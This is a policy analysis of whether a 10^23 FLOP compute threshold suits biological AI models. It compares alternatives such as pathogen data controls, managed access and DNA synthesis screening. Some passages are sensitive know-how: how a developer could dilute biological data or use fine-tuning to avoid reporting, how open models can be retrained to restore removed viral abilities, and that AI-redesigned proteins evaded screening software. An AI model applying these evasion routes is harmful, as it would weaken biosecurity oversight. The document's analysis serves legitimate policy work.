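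Epoch AI thought such a model might match or exceed smaller models trained only on biology. That is uncertain, because nobody has shown that a general model learns as much from a trillion protein tokens as a specialised one does. But the order's drafters had no evidence of the opposite, and the text would have let a developer escape the biological threshold by adding other data, without removing any biological data. A model with 20 billion parameters takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train on a trillion letters of DNA. Adding slightly more than a trillion tokens of ordinary text would bring the DNA below half of the training data, though the model would still have learned from all the DNA. At Jack Clark's 2024 prices, the extra training would cost about $80,000.

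### General models with further biological training

Some developers start with a general model and then train it on biological data. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how the company made GPT-4b micro by taking a scaled-down version of GPT-4o and training it further on data "composed mostly of protein sequences", along with biological text and protein structures. OpenAI did not publish how much compute either stage used.

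Suppose a laboratory takes Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens using 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The laboratory then trains it on another trillion tokens, all protein sequences, using 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

| What the regulator looks at | Biological share | Compute (FLOP) | Above the biological threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's whole training | 3% | 1.8 × 10^24 | No, because the share is too small |
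| The laboratory's training only | 100% | 4.8 × 10^22 | No, because the compute is too low |
| The share from the laboratory's training, the compute from the whole | 100% | 1.8 × 10^24 | Yes |

The order applied to "any model that was trained" in a certain way, which suggests considering all of a model's training together. Commerce's proposed rule would have applied to each training run separately, and its definition of a training run included fine-tuning. If Commerce had used the same approach in its biological survey, it would have assessed the laboratory's run by itself. The run would have been reportable with three trillion protein tokens, which take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but not with one trillion.

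The reading in the last row is hard to justify because it combines figures from two different sets of training. Still, it comes closest to how people would describe the result, as a protein model that took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to make.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, and developers made 253 of them by fine-tuning an existing model, most often ESM-2, an older protein model. If the starting model is itself biological, the training data is clearly mostly biological, but the compute total still depends on whether the regulator counts the original training. If a university group fine-tuned a model as large as the biggest ESM3 for an afternoon, the result would be well above 10^23 FLOP with the original training included and far below it otherwise.

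Excluding the original training would ignore changes that take little compute but matter for safety. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of Evo, a model trained on DNA. To make misuse harder, its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. They then published the model's parameters. Within weeks, other scientists had trained it further on harmless viruses that infect humans, and someone could do the same with dangerous ones.

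### Possible repairs

A lawmaker who wanted to keep a compute threshold for biology could rewrite the clause in several ways. The table tests four versions, with illustrative figures, on the models discussed above. Apart from the threshold on biological compute, each version also requires more than 10^23 FLOP of training in total. The test counts all of a model's training and assumes one letter per token for proteins.

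| Model | Over 10^23 FLOP on biological data | At least 25% of raw characters | Intended mainly for biology | Over 500 billion letters of listed data types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and English, one letter per token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DNA and English, six letters per token | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Largest ESM3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a rough estimate |
| General model, 5% biological | Yes | No | No | Yes |
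| Qwen3-8B with protein training | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A threshold on the compute spent on biological data would close the gap between the order's two thresholds. A developer could no longer avoid the law by adding English text, because the biological compute would stay the same. Tokenisation would still affect the compute count, but the difference would at least reflect real work, since the chips perform six times as many operations on the DNA when each letter is a token. The main drawback is that the threshold would cover many general models. A developer that uses 10^25 FLOP would reach it if 1% of its tokens were biological. Developers of general models would therefore have to measure how much biological data they use, although a program could find long strings of DNA or protein letters fairly easily.

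A percentage with a stated unit is easier to apply and would settle most arguments about "primarily". Counting raw characters gives the same answer for both versions of the DNA and English model. But a percentage would cover the general model in the table only if it were set at about 1% of characters, and at that level the law would no longer single out biological models. Characters are also an awkward unit for protein structures, which have no natural representation as text.

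A definition by intended use depends on what the developer made the model for, not on its training data. It handles further training best, because anyone who trains a chatbot on a trillion protein tokens has a biological purpose. The purpose would have to be biology in general, not weapons. This definition would miss a general model that happens to be good at biology, and a developer could avoid the law by describing its model vaguely.

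In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) suggest a related, capability-based test for the EU, under which the European Commission could treat a model as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of distinct tasks within one specialised field. They also point out that the AI Act's criteria for designating models with systemic risk mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. This mention doesn't define what training data would make a model biological, however. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the compute for the smallest ESM3, but that figure is for the largest. By the 6ND estimate, training the smallest on one pass through the data would take about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so it is probably below both the Commission's 10^23 figure and the US order's.

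A list of data types would settle whether structures, labels and synthetic sequences count. Lawmakers could borrow from a 2022 US order on biotechnology, which defines "biological data" as information derived from "the structure, function, or process of a biological system(s)". That definition covers everything in ESM3's training data except perhaps the synthetic part, but it is too broad to use alone because it would also include hospital records and photographs of birds. A list also can't replace "primarily", because it doesn't specify how much of the listed data a model must be trained on to qualify. The minimum quantity in the table solves this and covers all five models, but it would also cover any large chatbot whose developer had included the main public databases in its training data.

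Bloomfield and colleagues' draft covers models trained with very large computational resources, such as more than 10^26 operations, on "very large quantities" of sequence or structure data. This avoids "primarily" but does not specify the quantity, and a 10^26 threshold would miss every model in the table. They would also cover models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its ability to cause a pandemic. For those models, the share of biological data would not matter.

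The best replacement for the order's clause is probably a threshold on the compute spent on listed types of data. The list should include synthetic sequences, and the total should include the original developer's training. This threshold gives a defensible result for each model in the table. It would exclude the Qwen3-8B model, but it would also exclude a model trained from scratch with the same amount of compute on proteins. The drawback is that developers of general models would have to submit more notifications.

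## Do larger biological models pose greater risks?

A threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biology makes sense if models above it tend to be more dangerous than those below it. Only a handful of models are known to be above it, and they are not obviously the most worrying. More compute tends to improve a biological model, but the model's training data and purpose seem to matter more to the risk of misuse.

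### Which models exceed 10^23 FLOP?

For its 2024 study, Epoch AI collected biological sequence models from papers, benchmark leaderboards and download statistics, and plotted the training compute of 46 of them. The only primarily biological model above the US order's threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B, which the Chinese biotechnology company BioMap Research built with Tsinghua University. At least three more have crossed it since.

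| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (proteins) | BioMap Research and Tsinghua University | July 2023 | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 |
| ESM3, largest version (proteins) | EvolutionaryScale | June 2024 | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 |
| ESM C 6B (proteins) | EvolutionaryScale | December 2024 | 6 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Evo 2, larger version (DNA) | Arc Institute and partners | February 2025 | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 |

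The xTrimoPGLM figure matches the 6ND estimate for 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The hardware gives a looser check. The developers used 768 Nvidia A100 chips from January 18 to June 30, 2023, which could have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 operations at full speed. A total of 6 × 10^23 would mean 18% utilisation, which is low but believable. The developers were still training the model when they published their paper, so the final total may be higher.

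EvolutionaryScale reported the ESM3 figure itself, and the ESM C figure comes from the model's description, which AlphaNeural reposted as *ESMC 6B*. To use that much compute with only 6 billion parameters, ESM C must have trained on about 6.6 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as the largest ESM3.

The table's figure for Evo 2, described in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), is the 6ND estimate for 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which leaves out the extra compute needed to train on very long passages. A smaller version of Evo 2, with 7 billion parameters, would have reached 10^23 FLOP after 2.4 trillion letters, about a quarter of the data set.

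Compute for these models has grown much more slowly than Epoch AI found in 2024. At eight- to tenfold a year, the record for training compute would have risen thirty- to fortyfold between xTrimoPGLM and Evo 2, but it rose less than fourfold. In a later analysis of 361 biological models, Epoch AI found that growth had slowed around 2021. Since then, the compute of the leading protein and DNA language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 6. The compute of specialised models, such as those that predict protein shapes, has grown about 2.2-fold a year, and the leading specialised models use roughly a tenth as much compute as the leading language models.

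In its February 2026 database, Epoch AI estimated that the largest biological training runs used around 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute used in frontier AI training. The list of models above 10^23 FLOP is probably incomplete. Epoch AI had compute estimates for only 163 of the 361 models in its earlier analysis, and it knows little about the models pharmaceutical companies train for their own use. It thinks it is unlikely to have missed a published model far above the trend, because such models attract attention.

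The compute estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* estimates the training compute of DNABERT, an early DNA model, in two ways. The estimate based on chips and training time is 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, while the one based on counting operations is 8.1 × 10^19. The difference hardly matters because both figures are far below the threshold. But Epoch AI allows for an error of about a factor of 30 in its most speculative estimates, so a model it lists at 10^22 FLOP could be on either side of the threshold.

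### Does more compute make a biological model better?

Larger biological models do pose greater risks, up to a point. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the protein model ESM-2 at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each version trained on about 315 billion tokens, so the largest took 375 times as much compute as the smallest.

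They tested the models on ProteinGym, a collection of experiments in which scientists altered proteins and measured how well each altered version worked. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if a model ranks the altered proteins in the same order as the experiment did and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The largest model's average score was higher than the smallest model's by 0.20 for viral proteins and 0.23 for other proteins.

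All of that improvement happened well below the US order's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. By the 6ND estimate, the largest of these models took 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about an eighteenth of the threshold. Larger models can do better still on some tasks. Epoch AI's 2024 study reports that the larger xTrimoPGLM outperformed Meta's 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 on most benchmarks.

Adding data has a less regular effect. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, compared 14 protein models, each trained on a different year's version of a public protein sequence database, from 2011 to 2024. The ProteinGym score rose and fell across the years, and it dropped between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained about a billion sequences. The best year's model averaged 0.38.

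Results for individual tasks varied widely around the average. Scores rose most consistently in experiments that measured how well a whole organism survived or grew, and moved erratically or stayed flat in others. Scores also improved more for proteins with many known relatives than for those with few. For one well-studied bacterial protein, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 as the database grew. A regulator who knew only how much data or compute a developer had used could not have predicted which of these results would occur.

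Laboratory measurements helped far more than extra sequences. When Spinner and colleagues used 10% of the measurements in each experiment to train a simple predictor on top of the protein model, the average score rose from 0.38 to 0.52. With 80%, it reached about 0.675. These gains overstate what the predictor had learned, because changes at the same position could appear in both the training and test data. In a stricter test where no position appeared in both, more measurements still improved the results, while the year of the sequence database made no consistent difference. Training such a predictor takes very little compute, so it would add little to an operation count.

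A model specialised for one task can also outperform a much larger general model at that task. *Beyond the Black Box* compared how well several programs judged changes to a human gene linked to blood-vessel disease. Each program's score was the chance that it would rate a harmful change as worse than a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The smaller version of Evo 2, which had no training specific to the task, scored 0.708. AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind adapted from AlphaFold to judge such changes in proteins, scored 0.935. The comparison covered only 39 variants of one gene, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

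In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI concluded that data availability and quality seem to limit biological AI more than compute does. It suspected that compute matters even less for abilities relevant to misuse. This is a judgement about the field rather than an experimental result, but it carries some weight because Epoch AI specialises in tracking compute.

### Leaving out the viruses

Maiwald and colleagues separated the effect of data from that of compute. At each model size, they trained one version on the full data set and others on data sets without some or all of the viral proteins. Every version of a given size used the same amount of training compute, so counting operations could not distinguish them.

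Removing the viral proteins hardly affected the models' ability to predict hidden units in other proteins. The 650-million-parameter model did much worse on viral proteins, typically giving the correct unit about a third less probability than before. The largest model's ProteinGym score for viral proteins fell by 0.124.

More compute mostly strengthened abilities that the training data supported. A 375-fold increase in compute, from the smallest model to the largest, raised the viral ProteinGym score by 0.196 when the training data included viral proteins, but by only 0.071 when it did not.

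The average drop came largely from one family of viruses, and for some other families the scores barely changed. The three smallest models showed no statistically significant fall in this score, perhaps because they had little viral ability to lose. Filtering is therefore an uneven safeguard, and further training can undo it in a model that anyone can download.

Developers of some of the best-known models have filtered their data in this way. For the small, open version of ESM3, EvolutionaryScale removed virus-related training data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. According to Maiwald and colleagues' summary of the developers' own tests, the small ESM3 became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but lost little ability elsewhere.

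Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of Evo 2's training data. According to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*, when researchers prompted the model for viruses that infect humans, its output was no better than random DNA. Evo 2 used the most training compute of any model in the table, yet as released it was poor at one of the tasks regulators fear most.

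Even without a filter, total compute is a poor measure of how much a model has learned from viruses. Epoch AI found in 2024 that about 2% of the entries in the UniProtKB protein database were viral, and only some of those came from known pathogens. If a developer sampled the database evenly, a training run of 10^23 FLOP would use about 2 × 10^21 FLOP on viral proteins. A run of 4 × 10^21 FLOP on viral proteins alone would use twice as much and remain far below the threshold.

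### Ranking tools by what they do

The 2025 Global Risk Index, by the research institute RAND Europe and the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, assessed AI-enabled biological tools. This category includes sequence models as well as programs for tasks such as vaccine design and laboratory automation.

According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), literature searches and expert suggestions produced 1,131 tools in eight functional categories, such as protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogen properties. (A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), gives the total as 1,107.) The researchers found 367 tools with potentially frontier capabilities and chose 57 for detailed assessment, aiming for a variety of tasks, designs and possible misuses. They assessed each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities,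 maturity and accessibility, and combined the results into a single score.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern. Several of these could help predict which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Another 15 were rated "Amber", for which RAND recommends case-by-case follow-up, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. The team chose the 57 for their advanced capabilities and variety, so the 23% rated Red can't be generalized to all biological tools.

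The tools are also easy to obtain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that 82.5% of the 57 tools had at least one open-source component and that 8 of the 13 most concerning tools (61.5%) were fully open source. The second figure may partly reflect the scoring method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the tools' high misuse potential to both their capabilities and their accessibility, so being open would have pushed a tool toward Red. The review also found no correlation between misuse-relevant capability and accessibility across the tools. This finding avoids the scoring problem and suggests that developers were not holding back the more dangerous tools.

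Zakaria's outline of the scoring does not list training compute, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of the index with compute. Outsiders can't make one from Zakaria's account or RAND's summary, because both give counts and categories without naming the Red tools. Withholding the names avoids directing attackers to those tools, but it also deprives legislators of the evidence they would need to judge a compute threshold.

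If the table of models above 10^23 FLOP is complete and all four were among the 13 Red tools, the biological threshold would have covered at most 4 of the 13. A few more could exceed 10^23 FLOP if they use a general language model, but such a model would not be primarily biological. Zakaria of RAND Europe points out that many biological tools need only modest compute and open data, and often escape controls designed for large language models. The index therefore does not support the idea that a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover most of the tools that worried its assessors.

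### ESM3 and the steps to an attack

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues studied one model family more closely in their 2026 paper on ESM3 and the EU AI Act. They used a "biorisk chain" of seven steps, from forming the intention to attack to releasing a biological agent. Based on ESM3's published abilities, they judged that the model could make four of these steps easier, including designing an agent and learning from tests.

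Qureshi and colleagues focused on the smallest version of ESM3 because anyone can download and run it. The two larger versions are available only through EvolutionaryScale's online service, which includes safety filters. The larger versions should do better on hard tasks, but Qureshi and colleagues consider the core functions the same. They gave the wrong compute figure for the smallest version, and with the correct figure, their argument weakens the case for a 10^23 FLOP threshold. The version that concerns them most took perhaps 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold, and the one version above it is behind access controls.

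Their ratings are subjective, as they acknowledge, and come from the model's documentation, not from experiments. EvolutionaryScale also removed the viral data from the small version, so that version could be much less useful for work on a pathogen than a list of ESM3's general abilities suggests.

How much an easier step matters depends on the other steps. In the simplest case, the steps are independent and an attacker's chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. Doubling the chance at four steps would then make success sixteen times as likely. But if the attacker has no laboratory or cannot get the materials, the chance at another step is close to zero, and the overall chance remains close to zero even after the sixteenfold increase.

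Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, emphasise this second possibility. They want assessments to cover the whole chain, including materials, skills and laboratories, and thought the biological tools of the time were unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues reply that a tool doesn't have to solve every step to matter. They cite earlier work showing that making several steps easier raises the overall chance of an attack, assuming that a few actors are very capable and most are much less so. Both points can be true, because a tool may be no help to a person without a laboratory but a considerable help to a trained team that has one.

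No one knows whether a computer-designed sequence works until someone makes and tests it. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a summary of a National Academies study, reports that biological models still had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, similarly attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing.

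The need for laboratory work may not always limit the risk, however. Zakaria mentions an experiment in which researchers used generative models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the resulting viruses worked. The experiment shows that a genome designed on a computer can produce a working virus, but not that a model could design a human pathogen, since these viruses do not infect people and the researchers were experts. Connecting a biological tool to an AI agent that plans experiments could also change the risk without increasing the tool's training compute.

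### False alarms and misses

The 10^23 threshold would have produced false alarms by covering models whose developers had already reduced the danger. Evo 2's developers excluded human viruses, and EvolutionaryScale restricted access to its largest ESM3. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found the same pattern across more than 360 biological models. Fewer than 3% had any safeguards, but the most capable ones tended to have more. A regulator would therefore hear mostly from developers who had already thought about misuse.

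Only four known models are above the threshold, though, so false alarms would be a small burden if the duty were a short notification. A regulator might also want to know about a filtered model, since people can retrain it. And a new general ability, such as designing longer and more complex genomes, could well appear first in one of the largest models. The threshold could give some early warning of such abilities, even if it did poorly at identifying dangerous tools that already exist.

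The risky models that the threshold misses are a bigger problem. *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* reports that the original Evo, a predecessor of Evo 2, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion letters of DNA. That comes to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Evo 1.5, a version with 50% more training, would have taken 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers used Evo 1.5 to design new genes that worked. Those genes were not weapons, but the result shows that models below the threshold can design functional biological sequences.

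Smaller models can also spread more widely. Epoch AI's 2026 database has 58 models built on ESM-2, and even the largest ESM-2 model was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. If someone adapted an ESM-2 model to a dangerous task, neither the original training nor the adaptation would reach the threshold.

A lower threshold would cover some of these models but require many more notifications. At 10^22 FLOP, it would cover Evo 1.5 and, on Epoch AI's 2024 figures, more than a dozen other models. It would still miss the small ESM3 and the 3-billion-parameter models that Maiwald and colleagues trained with and without viral data. A threshold of 10^21 would cover all of these, but it would not distinguish between models trained with and without viral data, and it would cover much more ordinary university research.

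RAND could help settle how much training compute adds to assessments of a tool's risk. It is building an observatory that will keep the index up to date, with detailed assessments reserved for trusted government users. Without naming any tools, it could publish the correlation between risk scores and training compute, and the number of Red tools above 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. A strong correlation within a category, such as protein design, would support a separate compute threshold for that category. Without such a correlation, a regulator would have little reason to consider a tool's compute before considering what it does.

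## What could replace a compute line for biological models?

A government could act at several points between the laboratory that measures a virus and the company that ships synthetic DNA, without knowing how much compute anyone used.

| Approach | What triggers the rule | Who applies it | What it would mostly miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data controls | Producing new data on certain properties of dangerous viruses | A national board and local committees | Models trained on data that is already public |
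| Function-based review | A tool's purpose or demonstrated abilities | Funders, government assessors or developers | Abilities nobody anticipated |
| Managed access | A tool's estimated risk | The developer or a hosting platform | Tools people have already downloaded |
| DNA synthesis screening | An order for synthetic DNA or RNA | DNA suppliers | Unfamiliar threats, and DNA made in other ways |

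### Restricting new pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for data controls. It sorts biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels" according to what an AI model might learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone |
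| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| 2 | Host range, survival in the environment and evasion of detection, for viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with an accredited identity |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for viruses likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a particular use |
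| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than known natural strains | Users who pass a screening beforehand |

The vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment", where they send their code to the data and only checked results can leave. They could not take away the parameters of a model trained there on the most hazardous data. Health researchers in England already use one such system, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records, but nobody has shown that these environments can handle large AI training runs.

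In the United States, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. These would specify which virus families, types of data and quantities are covered. A lead scientist would classify a project's data before collecting any, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also bind privately funded laboratories, unlike much US research oversight.

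Bloomfield and colleagues think data is a better point of control than compute because AI is becoming easy to obtain, while biological data still takes money and expertise to produce. A simple calculation supports their view. Suppose a laboratory measures 4,000 variants of a protein that is 200 letters long. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on those variants for one pass takes about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly one seven-millionth of the US order's threshold, and would cost about one cent at Clark's 2024 prices. Few laboratories could make the measurements, whereas any compute threshold low enough to cover the fine-tuning run would be unworkable.

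Data controls could also make open models safer, because anyone who wanted to restore abilities that a developer had removed by filtering out viral data would have trouble getting that data.

The proposal assumes that laboratory measurements of what viruses do are the most dangerous kind of training data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise well from sequences. Their definitions are also vaguer than they would like. They criticise existing US policies for relying on scientists to judge whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", yet each of their own restricted levels covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. Replacing this wording with objective rules, which they expect the board to do, would be most of the work of putting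 the proposal into practice.

Even an unenforced list would help developers. Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, says there is no expert guidance on which data is risky, so some developers make their best guess about what to exclude (Euronews, 2026).

The controls would apply only to new data. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist, thinks trying to remove public data from the internet would probably fail and could harm research and public health. She expects the controls to work anyway, because most of the data for future models does not exist yet. A developer could still train on every virus genome published before the rules began. She also considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogen data alone would be enough.

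The objection from open science is strongest during an outbreak. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus bound to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using this data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that much of this data might have fallen under levels 3 and 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 somebody would have had to make that decision before knowing how far the virus would spread. An exemption that began automatically when a health agency reported a new human disease would avoid most of the delay, but it would also open up the data on a virus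 to which few people were immune.

Countries would also have to cooperate. If one country restricts a set of measurements and a laboratory elsewhere publishes similar ones, the restriction burdens researchers in the first country, but anyone can still train on the published data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the system can work in the long run only if all countries with significant biological laboratories adopt similar rules.

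For scientists, the main burdens would be delay and the expense of computing. The US National Institutes of Health already screens requests for human genetic data, and its committees can take months to review them. Secure environments with enough computing power to train AI would be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories could use.

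### Judging a tool by what it does

A rule based on a model's abilities would address the danger more directly than one based on its data, if someone could measure those abilities safely. Making a dangerous virus to test a model is rarely an option. Computer-based tests are safer, but they mostly compare a model's predictions with the results of experiments already done. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) judge that biological function still cannot be predicted reliably.

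A legislator would also have to decide how much ability is too much. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* predicts that risky abilities will emerge gradually, as models give more and more help, so any cut-off will be partly arbitrary.

Testing could cost a university more than training the model. A training run of 10^23 FLOP cost about $70,000 in 2024. According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), computer-based biology tests of chatbots cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it costs millions to study in a laboratory whether chatbots help people. Tests of specialised tools might cost more or less.

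Halstead therefore suggests that governments start by reviewing published research. Officials would list the abilities that worry them, search papers for tools that have them, and repeat the exercise regularly. They would keep the results confidential to avoid guiding attackers. The Global Risk Index assessed tools in much this way. This approach places no burden on laboratories and creates no new hazards, but it identifies tools late, because most leading biological tools are already free to download by the time papers about them are published.

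A review before training would come early enough to change the project. *Five Things* describes a paper from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security that proposes weighing a tool's risks and benefits when its developers first seek funding. Scientists usually build a biological tool for a specific job and know from the start if that job is, for example, predicting which mutations help a virus escape immunity, whereas a chatbot may pick up dangerous knowledge unintentionally. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also favours assessment before research begins, including a check for safer alternatives. Funders could easily add the necessary questions to their application forms. The approach suits narrow tools best, because the developers of a broad model like Evo 2 can't list everything it will be able to do. It would also miss companies that pay for their own research.

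*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) offers a way to rank tools by risk without new experiments. Developers would compare their tool with a list of possible misuses for its type, then consider whether the tool uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. In the paper's examples, a broad model trained on many kinds of protein or DNA, with no laboratory validation, gets the second-lowest of four risk levels. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments gets the highest. A compute threshold could easily reverse this order, since the broad model is more likely to exceed 10^23 FLOP.

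### Managing who can use a tool

Carter and Butchello wrote their risk levels to help developers decide who should have access to a model. Their report, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, distinguishes between downloading a complete model and using it through an online service. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, whereas a developer who offers it through a service can keep the safeguards in place and watch for unusual requests.

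At the lowest risk level, anyone could download the tool. At the next level, anyone could use it online, but downloading it would require something like an institutional email address. For a medium-risk tool, users would have to identify themselves to use it online and give a reason to download it. To download a high-risk tool, users would need a specific project, which the developer would verify from grant documents or with a colleague at the user's institution.

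Feldman and colleagues propose a similar three-tier scheme, modelled on the checks banks make to prevent money laundering. They argue that it makes more sense to check the user because filters on a model's inputs and outputs can't recognise a new biological threat. Such checks are least effective against a trained scientist with a legitimate job and bad intentions, who is also the kind of person a specialised tool could help most.

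Some developers already manage access for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind, for example, lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online but gives the parameters only to non-commercial users. Most developers do not manage access, and *Five Things* cites an Epoch AI survey which found that fewer than 1.5% of more than 1,100 biological models had any safeguards against misuse. Carter and Butchello's framework is voluntary, so a developer who prefers open release could ignore it, and nobody can withdraw a model once others have copied it.

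Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought checking email addresses would be little trouble for users. But a small laboratory with high staff turnover might struggle to maintain even that for years, and the higher levels would require money and continuing support. Checks of legitimacy also tend to favour well-known institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A hosted service, though, supplies the computing power and requires less technical skill, so it would give access to some researchers who could not run the downloaded model.

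### Screening DNA orders

Someone who has designed a dangerous sequence still has to make it. Many laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers, which can check orders regardless of how the customer got the sequence. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his company and others screen orders. The supplier compares each order with known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

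Suppliers formed a consortium for voluntary screening in 2009, but a supplier that skips the checks saves money and may win orders from those that do them. On June 3, 2026, a group published an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In the letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), they called the evidence on AI's current contribution to biological threats "genuinely mixed" and argued that screening makes sense whatever one thinks of AI. They also wanted suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat assembled from orders that looked harmless separately.

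The White House issued a new screening policy on November 5, 2026, replacing a 2024 framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more units with software verified by the standards agency NIST, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. With limited exceptions, new machines must not run any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

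Private laboratories that take no federal money are exempt, and a supplier that serves only them has no duty to screen. Congress could close that gap. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Tom Cotton that would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders, whoever the customer is. A related House bill, introduced on August 31, went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them. NTI wants legislators to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress.

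王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder, but warned that someone could split an order into short pieces and place them with several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford questioned whether NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly.

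AI creates a further problem, because most screening software looks for resemblance to known threats. In October 2025, researchers reported that some proteins redesigned by AI could evade this software in computer tests, although nobody showed that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. A longer-term answer is to screen for what a sequence does. The 2024 framework was due to move in that direction on October 13, 2026, but Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance less than two weeks before that date. NIST is now responsible for defining sequences of concern, and it faces the same difficulty in predicting function as anyone who tests biological models.

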